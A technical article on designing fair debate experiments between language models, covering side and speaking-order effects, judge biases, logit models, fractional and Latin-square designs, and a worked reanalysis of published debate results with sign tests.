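# Matched-pair designs for debate experiments between language models

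## What a debate experiment compares and what can distort it

In a debate between language models, two models argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a judge reads their arguments and picks a winner. The judge can be a person but is often a third language model, which makes it practical to run thousands of debates and count the verdicts. A matched-pair design arranges these debates so that the count reflects the models and not the conditions they argued under. The experimenter runs each debate twice, exchanging some condition between the two models the second time (such as the answer each must defend), and compares the verdicts.

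### One debate, from topic to verdict

In an invented example, models A and B debate whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. The experimenter assigns A the side for the ban and B the side against it. A gives the first speech, which makes it the starting speaker. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and declares A the winner.

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) published the prompts for debates of this kind in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*. The first model receives the topic, its side and an instruction to support that side zealously with logic, facts and evidence. The second model receives the opening speech and must rebut it before adding its own arguments. Each model then reads everything written so far and speaks once more, for four speeches in total. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 in the main experiments, reads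 the script under the neutral labels "Side 1" and "Side 2". It scores each side from 1 to 10 on criteria such as clarity, evidence and rebuttal, and names a winner.

Fair comparison matters for two uses of debate. The first is ranking models, which was the aim of Moniri and his co-authors. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) has the same aim and builds its debates on question-answering benchmarks. The second is supervision. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person could oversee systems more capable than themselves by letting two of them argue and judging the result. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges went from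 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker judge models showed no comparable gain in most settings.

In Irving's version, each debater picks its own answer. Most later experiments assign the answers, so one debater must defend the wrong one, and often both debaters are copies of the same model. These experiments then compare the correct answer with the wrong one. The advantage one side of a topic has regardless of who defends it, called the side effect, is therefore the main finding for someone testing supervision, but it distorts the results for someone ranking models. Speaking order and the judge's habits distort the results for both.

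### Why A might have won

A's victory in the car debate has at least five explanations besides A being the better debater.

The ban may be the easier side to argue. Moniri and his co-authors also had models debate themselves. Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, debated its own copy twice on each of 25 topics, and the same side won both times on 24 of them. A difference in skill can't explain this, since both debaters were the same model. Side 1 always opened, so speaking order could have contributed, but Side 2 won both runs on ten topics, so a uniform advantage for the opener can't fully explain the results. A side can be easier because better arguments exist for it, or because the judge already agrees with it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) suspected the second reason in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. In their simultaneous debates, the judge model gave 24 verdicts on each moral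 question as the debaters and their sides rotated, and it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time on average.

A may also have had the better speaking slot. The order effect is the advantage of speaking, or being shown to the judge, first or second. Published results differ on which position is better.

B may be a weak opponent. Llama-2-70b came out ahead of Vicuna-7b, a small open model, on 13 of Moniri's topics and behind on none. Against GPT-4, it came out ahead on none and behind on 21. Either pairing alone would give a misleading picture of how well Llama-2-70b debates.

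The judge may prefer A's writing style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the biases of five judge models on ordinary pairs of answers (not debates) and found a style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76, depending on the judge, compared with at most 0.04 for position. Self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour text from itself or from similar models, is a bias of the same kind. Swapping sides or speaking order does not cancel a style bias, because A keeps its style in every arrangement. Moniri and colleagues argue that the symmetry of their design makes the evaluation fair whatever the judge, but this does not hold for a judge that favours A's prose, only for one that favours the opener.

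A may also have been lucky. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so the same prompts produce different speeches each run. When Llama-2-7b debated itself twice on each topic, the winning side changed on only one, whether a college education is worth it. Side 1 won the first run by 8 points to 7 and Side 2 won the second by 9 to 8, although the set-up was identical.

### Sequential and simultaneous debate

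The car debate was sequential, so in each round the second speaker saw the first speaker's speech before writing its own. In a simultaneous debate, both models write their speeches for a round seeing only the transcript of earlier rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the simultaneous format, with three rounds and at most 150 words per argument.

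Over three sequential rounds, B can reply to all three of A's speeches, while A can reply only to B's first two. Over three simultaneous rounds, each model can reply to two of the other's speeches. The simultaneous format does not remove order altogether, because the judge still has to read one speech before the other. In the simultaneous debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debater called Alice always appears above the debater called Bob.

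Irving and colleagues anticipated the asymmetry between moving first and moving second, and listed three remedies. One is to have the agents move simultaneously, though they warned that this might make the game noisier or harder to learn. Another is to give the agent who moves second extra points, as the board game Go does with 6.5 points, but this requires smooth scores from judges, and no one knows how to obtain them. The third is to play two debates on each question, with each agent going first once, and let the judge decide who did better overall. This doubles the judge's reading and is essentially a matched pair.

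### Two kinds of swap

Experimenters use "swap" for two different operations. In a side swap, the models debate the same topic again but exchange sides, so A now opposes the car ban, B defends it, and both write new speeches. In a transcript swap, the judge sees the original speeches again with the two debaters' places exchanged, so that B's text comes first.

A transcript swap keeps the speeches the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the judge, though a judge model that samples its answers can also change its verdict by chance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models deciding legal disputes, reports that reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. A side swap shows whether A can also win from the other side, but every speech is new, so chance differences between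 the speeches can again affect the result.

Khan and colleagues flipped the debaters' assigned answers and averaged the results, because some answers are easier to defend. They also had model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' order exchanged. Both swaps increase the size of an experiment. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, four models made six pairs, so each question needed six debates, or 12 with the sides swapped. In simultaneous debates, swapping the order of the transcript then doubled the verdicts from 12 to 24. Their sequential debates did not allow a transcript swap, because the second speaker's text replies to the first speaker's text from the same round and would make no sense if placed before it.

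For a sequential debate, the experimenter must instead change the starting speaker and run the debate again. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) did this in *When Order Matters*, using teams of three models that discuss a question and then vote, without an outside judge. They point out that this comparison measures the total effect of speaking order, because a new order changes both what the models write and where it appears in the transcript. A transcript swap measures only the effect of reading order, so the two results may differ.

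### The vocabulary of a fair comparison

Matching means comparing debates that agree in everything except the condition under study. All debates that share a topic and a pair of models, and differ only in side, starting speaker or judge, form a matched set. For the car ban, with one judge, the full set has four members:

| Debate | A's side | B's side | Starting speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for the ban | against | A |
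| 2 | for the ban | against | B |
| 3 | against | for the ban | A |
| 4 | against | for the ban | B |

This set crosses side with starting speaker, meaning that it combines every level of one factor with every level of the other. Two sides and two starting speakers give four debates. Adding three judges gives twelve verdicts from the same four debates, since each judge can read the same transcripts.

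Suppose the experimenter runs only debates 1 and 4. A defends the ban and opens in the first, then opposes it and speaks second in the other. Side and starting speaker are then confounded, because they always change together and their effects can't be separated. Moniri and colleagues use this arrangement, since Side 1 always opens in their prompts. Each model still takes each role once, so the comparison between the models remains valid, but readers cannot tell from the tables whether Side 1 won a topic because it had the better case or because it went first. Confounding is more harmful when it affects the quantity of interest. Kenton and colleagues report, from private communication, that when Khan's team showed debates in a single order, the correct answer always came first. A judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate in those debates, which is a good reason for the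 transcript swap that Khan's team used elsewhere.

Counterbalancing requires fewer debates than full crossing. The experimenter spreads the conditions over the topics so that each model is assigned each condition equally often, without running every combination on every topic. Model A could speak first for the car ban, then second for a different proposal on the next topic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used counterbalancing in debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. The debater labelled A always spoke first, but it accused the true culprit in two stories and an innocent suspect in the other two, so speaking first did not coincide with being right. However, the order never changed within a story, so the effect of order could be estimated only by comparing different stories, and four stories is a small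 sample.

Two factors interact when the size of one's effect depends on the level of the other. Suppose that A, defending the ban, wins 80% of debates when it opens and 60% when it speaks second, but wins 50% from either slot when it opposes the ban. Opening raises its win rate by 20 points when it defends the ban and by nothing when it opposes it, so the average effect of 10 points is wrong for both sides. Interactions also occur in real debates. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that all four of their models were more persuasive when defending the position they already favoured, so how strong a side is depends partly on which model argues it.

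### Matching against random assignment

Swapping sides on every topic gives each model the easier side equally often, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which side that is. Tossing a coin before each debate to assign sides is also fair, but it balances them only on average. Suppose A and B are equally good, the easier side wins 80% of the time, and there are 20 topics with one debate each. In about 12% of such experiments, one of the models gets the easier side at least 14 times. With a 14 to 6 split, that model should win 62% of the debates without being any better.

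With 2,000 topics, the coin would rarely move the win rate by much more than a percentage point, so the case for matching is weaker. Kenton and colleagues compared debates in one randomly chosen order with debates in both orders, using tasks of 128 questions each and generating new debates for the reversed order. Using both orders made no significant difference to the judges' mean accuracy and reduced variance only slightly. They concluded that randomising the position of the answers is enough. That seems right for their purpose, because they were measuring accuracy averaged over many questions, and randomising spread the judges' position bias evenly over right and wrong answers without removing it. Their result is much less reassuring for somebody with 25 topics who wants to know whether A beats B.

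Randomisation has two advantages over matching. Without side swaps, each debate that would have repeated a topic can cover a new one. Randomisation also balances, on average, conditions that nobody thought to list, whereas matching balances only those the experimenter names. An experiment can easily combine the two by matching on side and starting speaker and randomising the rest.

### The quantity to estimate

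The experimenter wants to know how much more often A would win than B under equal conditions. For two debaters, a judge and a fixed set of questions, Khan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks the first debater's answer. They average it over both assignments of the answers and call the first debater more persuasive if the average exceeds one half. For the sequential car debate, the average must also cover both starting speakers, with equal weight on all four rows of the table. If A's average win rate is W and there are no draws, B wins 1 − W of the time, and the difference is W − (1 − W), or 2W − 1. For example, if A wins 60% of the debates, it wins 20 percentage points more often than B.

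The number means little until the experimenter states which opponents, judges and topics it covers. With GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-13b lost to Mixtral-8x7B by 0 topics to 5, with the rest tied. When Moniri and colleagues repeated the debates with Llama-3-70b as judge, Llama-2-13b won 8 to 4. The overall winner stayed the same against every other opponent. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* reports similar stability: four debaters kept their ranking under six of seven judges, and the seventh, the weakest, could not tell them apart. The choice of topics also limits what the number shows. The 25 topics in Moniri's list include whether golf is a sport and whether there is really a Santa Claus, and a model that argues those well may not argue well about monetary policy.

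## How crossing separates the model from the side and the speaking order

The four debates about the car ban vary which side A defends and who speaks first. A short equation relates these conditions, and A's skill, to A's chance of winning. An experimenter can use it to work out in advance which influences a given set of debates will separate.

### The equation for one topic

Let "for the ban" be side 1 and "against the ban" be side 2. For one topic, one pair of models and one judge, suppose that

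logit P(A wins) = θ + δx + γz + κxz

where x is +1 if A defends side 1 and −1 if it defends side 2, and z is +1 if A speaks first and −1 if it speaks second.

P(A wins) is A's chance of winning, and "logit" converts that chance to log-odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Log-odds of −1 correspond to 27%, 0 to 50%, 0.5 to 62%, 1 to 73% and 3 to 95%. We can add effects in log-odds without pushing a probability past 100%. A gain of 1 raises 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%.

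The Greek letters stand for four effects:

- θ (theta) is A's advantage over B, averaged over both sides and both speaking slots. Someone ranking models wants this number.
- δ (delta) is the side effect. It is positive if side 1 is easier to win from, whoever defends it.
- γ (gamma) is the order effect. It is positive if speaking first helps.
- κ (kappa) is the interaction. The product xz equals +1 whenever side 1 opens the debate, whichever model defends it, and −1 whenever side 2 opens. So κ is the amount by which A's advantage over B grows when side 1 opens and falls when side 2 opens.

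If A and B are copies of the same model, exchanging them changes nothing, so θ and κ must both be zero. Only δ and γ remain, which makes debates between copies useful for measuring the effects of the conditions alone.

Statisticians have long used a simpler version of this equation for chess and team sports. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one player beats another equal the difference between their strengths, so θ here is A's strength minus B's. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added a term, coded +1 and −1 like z, for the advantage of playing white or at home. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, argues that this advantage need not be constant, since stronger chess players may exploit the white pieces better. His evidence for this is weak (at most a slight rise among the strongest players in 11,802 decisive games), but the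 possibility is a reason not to assume that a γ measured on two small models holds for two large ones.

Even within one pair, δ and γ are averages over the two models. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a version of that model for sports in which each team has one strength at home and another away. If each debater likewise has one strength when opening and another when speaking second, γ is the average of what A and B each gain by opening. Similarly, δ is zero if A argues side 1 better than side 2 and B argues side 2 better than side 1 by the same amount.

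### Recovering four effects from four runs

Putting the values of x and z into the equation gives the log-odds of an A win in each debate of the matched set:

| Run | A's side (x) | A's slot (z) | xz | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | side 1 (+1) | first (+1) | +1 | θ + δ + γ + κ |
| 2 | side 1 (+1) | second (−1) | −1 | θ + δ − γ − κ |
| 3 | side 2 (−1) | first (+1) | −1 | θ − δ + γ − κ |
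| 4 | side 2 (−1) | second (−1) | +1 | θ − δ − γ + κ |

Each of δ, γ and κ appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus. Adding the four rows therefore leaves 4θ, and the average is θ. The other effects come from contrasts, which are sums in which some rows count negatively. Writing L1 to L4 for the four log-odds:

- θ = (L1 + L2 + L3 + L4) / 4
- δ = (L1 + L2 − L3 − L4) / 4
- γ = (L1 − L2 + L3 − L4) / 4
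- κ = (L1 − L2 − L3 + L4) / 4

The contrast for δ compares the runs in which A defends side 1 with those in which it defends side 2. Since A opens once in each group, the order effect drops out. The contrast for γ compares the runs in which A opens with those in which it speaks second, and the side effect drops out in the same way.

In the earlier invented case, A wins 80%, 60%, 50% and 50% of the time in runs 1 to 4, so the log-odds are 1.39, 0.41, 0 and 0. The formulas give θ = 0.45, δ = 0.45, γ = 0.25 and κ = 0.25. A is the better debater, the ban is the easier side, and opening helps. The interaction is as large as the order effect because opening helped A on only one side.

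These formulas use the chance of winning in each run, but a single verdict gives only a win or a loss, and one win out of one has infinite log-odds. An experimenter must therefore either repeat each run many times or pool many topics and fit the equation to all of them at once. Averaging the win rates themselves is simpler and also fair to both models, but it distorts the size of the gap between them.

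### What two runs can show

The two-run design of Moniri and colleagues, in which side 1 always opens, keeps only runs 1 and 4, so x always equals z.

The average of L1 and L4 is θ + κ, and half their difference is δ + γ. The side and order effects therefore don't bias the comparison between the models, but the design can't separate them from each other. It also estimates A's advantage only for debates that side 1 opens.

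Runs 2 and 3 are the other half of the matched set. In both, side 2 opens and x equals −z. Their average is θ − κ, and half their difference is δ − γ. An easy side 1 and a helpful opening slot offset each other in this half-difference, so a value near zero can mean that both effects are absent or that both are large.

An experimenter could also pick two runs that share a condition, and this is worse for ranking models:

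| Runs | What stays fixed | Average log-odds | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | side 1 opens | θ + κ | δ + γ |
| 2 and 3 | side 2 opens | θ − κ | δ − γ |
| 1 and 3 | A opens | θ + γ | δ + κ |
| 1 and 2 | A defends side 1 | θ + δ | γ + κ |

With runs 1 and 3, the models exchange sides but A always opens, so the whole order effect counts as skill. With runs 1 and 2, the whole side effect counts as skill instead. No two runs isolate θ without an assumption, but assuming that κ is small is usually safer than assuming that γ or δ is small.

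Repeating the same two runs does not separate δ from γ. In an example from Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), a chemist makes two runs at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200° with 1.5%. Temperature and catalyst are confounded, so no analysis can divide the change in yield between them, however many runs the chemist adds at those settings. Repeating runs 1 and 4 a thousand times would likewise estimate only the sum δ + γ, though very precisely.

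Whether κ matters depends on which debates the experimenter wants to study. In the invented example, θ + κ is 0.69 and θ − κ is 0.20, so under even conditions A would win 67% of debates that the ban's defender opens and 55% of those that its opponent opens. If the proposer of a motion always speaks first in the debates of interest, as in many human formats, then θ + κ is the right quantity and the missing runs aren't needed. An experimenter who wants to know which model argues better in general needs runs with both speaking orders.

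### Why a fair average can hide a real difference

Suppose that A is better than B, with θ = 0.5, and that order has no effect. On a topic with equally easy sides, A wins 62% of its debates. The following table shows what happens to its win rate after a side swap as side 1 becomes easier:

| Side effect δ | A wins on side 1 | A wins on side 2 | Average | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 24 points |
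| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 20 points |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 11 points |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 5 points |

A's lead falls from 24 points to 5, even though A's skill is the same in every row and no average is biased towards either model. At δ = 3, A wins 97% of the time when it has the easy side, and B wins 92% of the time when B has it. Either model usually wins from that side, so the difference in skill changes few results.

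Averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates would avoid the shrinkage, since 3.5 and −2.5 still average to 0.5. Medical statisticians call this shrinkage noncollapsibility. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. The patients' starting odds vary enormously, so the odds ratio computed from the averaged probabilities is only about 1.6. The treatment is randomised and unconfounded, and the drop comes entirely from averaging probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the log-odds.

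Daniel and colleagues also point out that an effect of zero stays zero under this averaging. In a balanced debate experiment, equally good models still win 50% each, so the shrinkage won't make the worse model look better, but it does make a real difference harder to detect. If the equation holds with θ = 0.5 on every topic, an experimenter who swaps sides once per topic needs about 60 topics for an 80% chance of a significant result (at the 5% level) when δ is 0, and about 360 when δ is 3, which makes lopsided topics inefficient for ranking models.

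The shrinkage also affects comparisons between experiments. In the two-run design, it depends on δ + γ when side 1 opens and on δ − γ when side 2 opens. With θ = 0.5, δ = 2, γ = 1 and no interaction, A wins 52% of debates if side 1 opens and 60% if side 2 opens. Two teams could therefore test the same models on the same topic, both with a proper swap, and report leads of 5 and 20 points because they had different sides open.

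### What balancing cannot cancel

The equation describes one topic and one judge. θ may differ on another topic, and swapping sides and order does not account for this because all four runs use the same topic. Suppose A's advantage is +1 on scientific topics and −1 on moral ones. A list with equal numbers of each gives an average of zero, while a list with more scientific topics gives A a positive average. Both averages are correct for their own lists. A claim about debating in general needs a wider range of topics and a separate result for each kind.

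The choice of judge creates the same difficulty. In Moniri's experiments, changing the judge reversed the result between Llama-2-13b and Mixtral, even though both comparisons were balanced. Averaging over the two judges would describe neither judge's results well. θ also includes any preference the judge has for A's prose.

The judge's instructions can also change the order effect. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judge models pairs of answers from a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. With a neutral instruction, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 87% of the time in one display order and 78% in the other. Under a stricter instruction, which led it to declare far more ties, the figures were 46% and 72%, so the better answer now did better in the second order. Averaged over both instructions, the order effect was not statistically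 significant. The study could not rule out that a change in how the model was running caused the reversal, and it tested single answers, not debates. Still, an average γ near zero is weak evidence that order never matters.

### The cost of crossing everything

Six models make 15 pairs. If every pair debates 25 topics in all four runs, the experiment needs 15 × 25 × 4 = 1,500 debates. Three judges reading every transcript produce 4,500 verdicts. With four speeches per debate, the debaters write 6,000 speeches. Doubling the number of models to 12 raises the pairs to 66 and the debates to 6,600.

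*Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judge models favour certain model families, used a crossed design of this size on ordinary answers. Four judges each compared six pairs on 194 prompts in both display orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. The study also piloted a fifth judge, Falcon 40B, but left it out of the main analysis because it called 88.5% of comparisons a tie, against an average of 3.4% for the others. A short pilot can identify such a judge before an experimenter pays for thousands of its verdicts.

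Debates require more text generation than this comparison suggests. A model's ordinary answer to a prompt can be reused against every opponent, but a rebuttal answers one particular speech, so each pair needs new text. Simultaneous debates need less new text because they allow transcript swaps. Two side-swapped debates per topic, each read in both orders, then fill all four rows of the table. This halves the number of debates to 750 and keeps the number of verdicts at 4,500, but γ now measures only the effect of reading order.

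The number of pairs can also be reduced. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses a Swiss-style tournament, where the number of games for n debaters grows roughly as n log n instead of n².

### Running only a fraction

A fractional design runs only a chosen subset of the possible combinations. The two-run designs are half fractions, so they use 750 debates, half as many as the full set. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that each estimate from such a fraction is the sum of two effects, so the experimenter has to assume that the unwanted one is small. Using Moniri's design means assuming that κ is small compared with θ.

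Varying which side opens improves the design without adding debates. Side 1 opens on a random half of the topics and side 2 opens on the rest, with two side-swapped runs on each topic. The first group estimates θ + κ and the second θ − κ, so κ tends to cancel in the overall average. If γ is similar across topics, comparing δ + γ in the first group with δ − γ in the second also separates the average order effect from the average side effect. Because this comparison is between different topics, chance differences between them add noise, and side and order still can't be separated on any single topic. For 25 topics and a limited budget, this seems a better use of 50 debates per pair than having the same side open every debate.

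Running only a fraction of the possible combinations is riskier when there are more factors. Suppose the experimenter sends runs 1 and 4 to judge 1 and runs 2 and 3 to judge 2. Although each judge sees A on both sides and in both slots, this design can produce a false order effect. If judge 1 favours side 1 and judge 2 favours side 2, A gains a vote in exactly the two runs in which it speaks first. There is little reason to accept this risk with model judges, since having a second judge read a debate costs much less than running a second debate, but it may be unavoidable with paid human judges.

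Larger fractions do work for screening many factors at once. *TCARD* (2026) applied one to prompt design, where each prompt used exactly three of 15 optional instructions. The experiment ran 21 of the 455 possible prompts, each on the same 200 mathematics problems. Results from 21 prompts can suggest which instructions help on average, but 21 is too few to measure how each of the 105 pairs of instructions works together.

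An experimenter who starts with a fraction of the combinations can run the rest later. In NIST's example, eight more runs complete a four-factor design and allow the interactions between pairs of factors to be estimated separately. For debates, this works only if the same model versions are still available.

### Latin squares

A Latin square spreads one set of conditions over two others. In the definition of Montana State University's *Latin Square Designs*, each treatment appears exactly once in every row and once in every column. Here is one for model A against four opponents on four topics, where the numbers are the runs from the earlier table:

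| | Against B | Against C | Against D | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | run 1 | run 2 | run 3 | run 4 |
| Topic 2 | run 2 | run 1 | run 4 | run 3 |
| Topic 3 | run 3 | run 4 | run 1 | run 2 |
| Topic 4 | run 4 | run 3 | run 2 | run 1 |

Sixteen debates replace 64. Against every opponent, A defends each side twice and opens twice.

The saving depends on the effects adding together without interacting. The documentation for StatsDirect, a statistics program, warns that its Latin square test is valid only in that case. The teaching site Statistics By Jim adds that an experimenter cannot detect an interaction from the data, because each combination occurs only once.

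The assumption fails for debates because the easier side depends on the topic. Suppose side 1 is easier on topics 1 and 2, and side 2 is easier on topics 3 and 4. A would then have the easier side in all four debates against B and C, and the harder side in all four against D and E. Even if all five models were equally good, A would appear to beat B and C and lose to D and E. A Latin square is therefore a poor substitute for swapping sides, but it is more useful for assigning judges, provided that every pair of models still swaps sides on every topic.

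### The comparison with crossover trials

The side swap closely resembles a crossover trial in medicine, in which half the patients take treatment A and then treatment B, and the other half take them in the reverse order, so each patient serves as their own control. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) give an example with ten invented patients in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. Those who took A first scored 9.6 points higher on A than on B, and those who took B first scored 7.8 points higher on A. The average of these two differences, 8.7, estimates the treatment effect, much as the average over swapped debates estimates θ.

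The main worry in these trials is carry-over, where the first treatment still acts while the patient takes the second. If A's effect lingers, patients seem to do well on B and the estimate for A comes out too low. Doctors try to prevent this with a washout, a pause long enough for the first treatment to wear off. Of the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, 41% reported a washout and another 16% explained why they needed none.

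Analysis can't make up for a missing washout. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard for crossover trials, that the two-period design cannot distinguish carry-over from a treatment effect that differs between periods. They also advise against testing for carry-over and dropping the second period if the test is positive, because this biases the result. Before the trial starts, the investigator needs good grounds for believing that carry-over will be negligible.

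Carryover between runs is much easier to rule out with language models than with patients, whose first treatment can affect how they respond to the second. If two models start each debate in a fresh context, with no memory of earlier conversations, they can debate the car ban any number of times without one run affecting the next. All four runs on one topic can therefore be compared directly. This no longer holds if the debaters have a memory feature switched on, or if a judge reads several debates within one conversation.

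Changes over time are harder to exclude. A provider may update a model between Monday's runs and Thursday's, and if all the runs with A on side 1 took place on Monday and all those with A on side 2 on Thursday, the update would look like an effect of side. Usami and colleagues take this problem seriously even for separate calls with randomness set to zero. They repeated one of their studies with the calls in a different, balanced order and obtained the same result for all 816 valid verdicts, which is reassuring for that set-up. But they could not rule out effects of caching or simultaneous requests in general, and for a model reached through a provider's service they could verify only the name the service reported.

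Mixing the runs in time, instead of finishing one kind before starting the next, is a precaution that requires no extra resources. If a judge must read a whole matched set in one sitting, the reading order can also follow a crossover design. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines a design as balanced for carry-over from one period to the next if each treatment comes immediately before every other equally often. For four runs, the sequences 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 meet this condition when each is used for a quarter of the topics.

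A model that argues for the car ban but refuses to argue against it causes the same problem as a patient who drops out after the first period: the second result needed for the comparison is missing. If the experimenter keeps the half-finished set, the effect of the assigned side again biases the comparison between models. Discarding the set removes that bias but limits the result to topics on which both models will argue both sides.

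## Swapping sides on the same topic, with a worked analysis

The debates run by Moniri and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have since replaced their nine debaters (three Llama-2 models, Llama-3-70b, two Vicuna models, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), which date from 2023 and early 2024. But the appendix lists the winner and the judge's scores for almost every debate, by topic, so anyone can redo the analysis and see how swapping sides affects a result.

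Nine models make 36 pairs. Each pair debated 25 topics twice, swapping sides for the second debate, which made 1,800 debates in total. GPT-4 judged all of them. Each model also debated itself. Under the stated rule, a model wins a topic if it wins both debates on it, and the model that wins more topics wins the pairing.

Side 1 always opens, so the analysis below depends on the side effect δ and the order effect γ only through their sum, s = δ + γ. A positive s means that it is easier to win when arguing side 1 and speaking first.

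### What copies of one model show

When Llama-2-7b debated itself, the same side won both debates on 24 of the 25 topics, which was fairly typical. The appendix to Moniri and colleagues' paper includes debates between copies of the same model for eight of the nine models. Across those eight, the same side won both debates in 178 of 200 pairs, or 89%. If neither the side nor the speaking slot mattered, this would happen in about half the pairs.

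We can gauge the strength of the effect with the equation for one topic. If one side had a 94% chance of winning each debate on every topic, the same side would win both debates on 89% of topics. A 94% chance means s is about 2.8 in log-odds (or −2.8 where side 2 is easier), which is close to the most lopsided case considered earlier.

The easier side was often the same for every model. Side 1 won all 16 debates between copies of the same model on whether golf is a sport, and side 2 won all 16 on whether there is really a Santa Claus. Six more topics were equally one-sided, three for each side. GPT-4 judged all of these debates, so its opinions may explain some of this consistency.

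On the remaining 22 topics, one copy did better by chance. The copy that argued side 1 in the first debate did better on 12, and the other copy on 10. This is a check on the method, since a fair comparison between identical models should come out about even.

### Llama-2-7b against Llama-2-13b

The two smallest Llama-2 models differ mainly in size, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so we would expect the larger to have a modest advantage. In the first run of 25 debates, 13b defended side 1 on every topic and won 18 to 7. That run alone would give 13b a 72% win rate, which is significant under a simple binomial test (p = 0.043). In the second run, 7b defended side 1 and each model won 12 debates, with one tie, so an experimenter who ran only these debates would report no difference.

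Matching the two debates on each topic gives a clearer picture:

| Result over the two debates | Topics |
|---|---|
| 13b won both | 5 |
| 13b won one and tied the other | 1 |
| 7b won both | 0 |
| Side 1 won both, so each model won once | 12 |
| Side 2 won both, so each model won once | 7 |

Moniri and colleagues report this as 6 topics to 0, with 19 drawn. One of the six, whether the United States should keep daylight saving time, is the topic with a win and a tie. That result doesn't meet their own rule, so a strict count gives 5 to 0.

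On 17 of the 19 split topics, the side that won both debates also won both when two copies of 7b debated each other. The exceptions are the value of a college education, the only topic on which neither side won both debates between the copies, and homework, where the winning side changed. On most topics, the extra 6 billion parameters were not enough to win from the harder side.

A larger gap in skill can overcome it. GPT-4 won both debates against Llama-2-7b on 24 topics, including Santa Claus.

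### Why the side effect cancels

The equation explains why the topics that one model wins twice are the ones to count. Leave out the interaction κ for now. Model A's log-odds of winning are θ + s when it defends side 1 and θ − s when it defends side 2. Let p₁ and p₂ be the corresponding chances, so that

p₁ / (1 − p₁) = e^(θ + s) and p₂ / (1 − p₂) = e^(θ − s).

Suppose that chance affects the two debates independently. A then wins both with probability p₁p₂, and B wins both with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Dividing the first by the second gives

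P(A wins both) / P(B wins both) = e^(θ + s) × e^(θ − s) = e^(2θ).

The s has disappeared. However lopsided a topic is, A wins it outright e^(2θ) times as often as B does. With θ = 0.5, that ratio is 2.72:

| Combined effect s | A wins both | B wins both | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 89.9% |

A lopsided topic is much less likely to have an outright winner, but when it does, the odds that the winner is A are the same as on any other topic. An experimenter can therefore pool outright wins from topics with very different side advantages without estimating those advantages.

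For the split topics, the same calculation cancels θ instead of s. Side 1 wins both debates with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and side 2 wins both with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2s), so the number of split topics each side wins gives information about the topics but not about which model is better.

If κ is not zero, θ + κ replaces θ throughout, as in any design where side 1 always opens.

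### The sign test

If A and B are equally good, θ is zero and the ratio e^(2θ) is 1, so each topic with an outright winner is like a fair coin toss. The sign test gives the probability that fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a score of 6 to 0, the chance that all six go to the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁶, so p = 0.031. For the strict score of 5 to 0, it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

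Whether the result is significant at the usual 5% level thus depends on one tied debate about daylight saving time, so it matters little which side of the threshold the result falls on. The evidence modestly favours 13b.

The outright wins also give an estimate of θ, which is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. This estimate is infinite when the wins are 6 to 0. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to infinity, so six topics can be enough to suggest which model is better, but they provide very little information about how much better it is.

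With fewer than six outright wins, no result can reach the 5% significance level. On the printed scores, eight of the 36 pairs fail a sign test. Llama-2-70b, for example, beat Mixtral by 2 to 1 and lost to GPT-3.5 by 1 to 2, with the other 22 topics drawn in each case. Such pairs still get an overall winner in the paper because its rule needs only a majority, but these scores could easily reverse in a rerun.

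The ranking as a whole looks more reliable than the order of its closest pairs. Moniri and colleagues compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The two rankings put 3 of the 36 pairs in opposite orders, a share of 0.0833, which is known as the normalised Kendall distance.

### Older tests with the same logic
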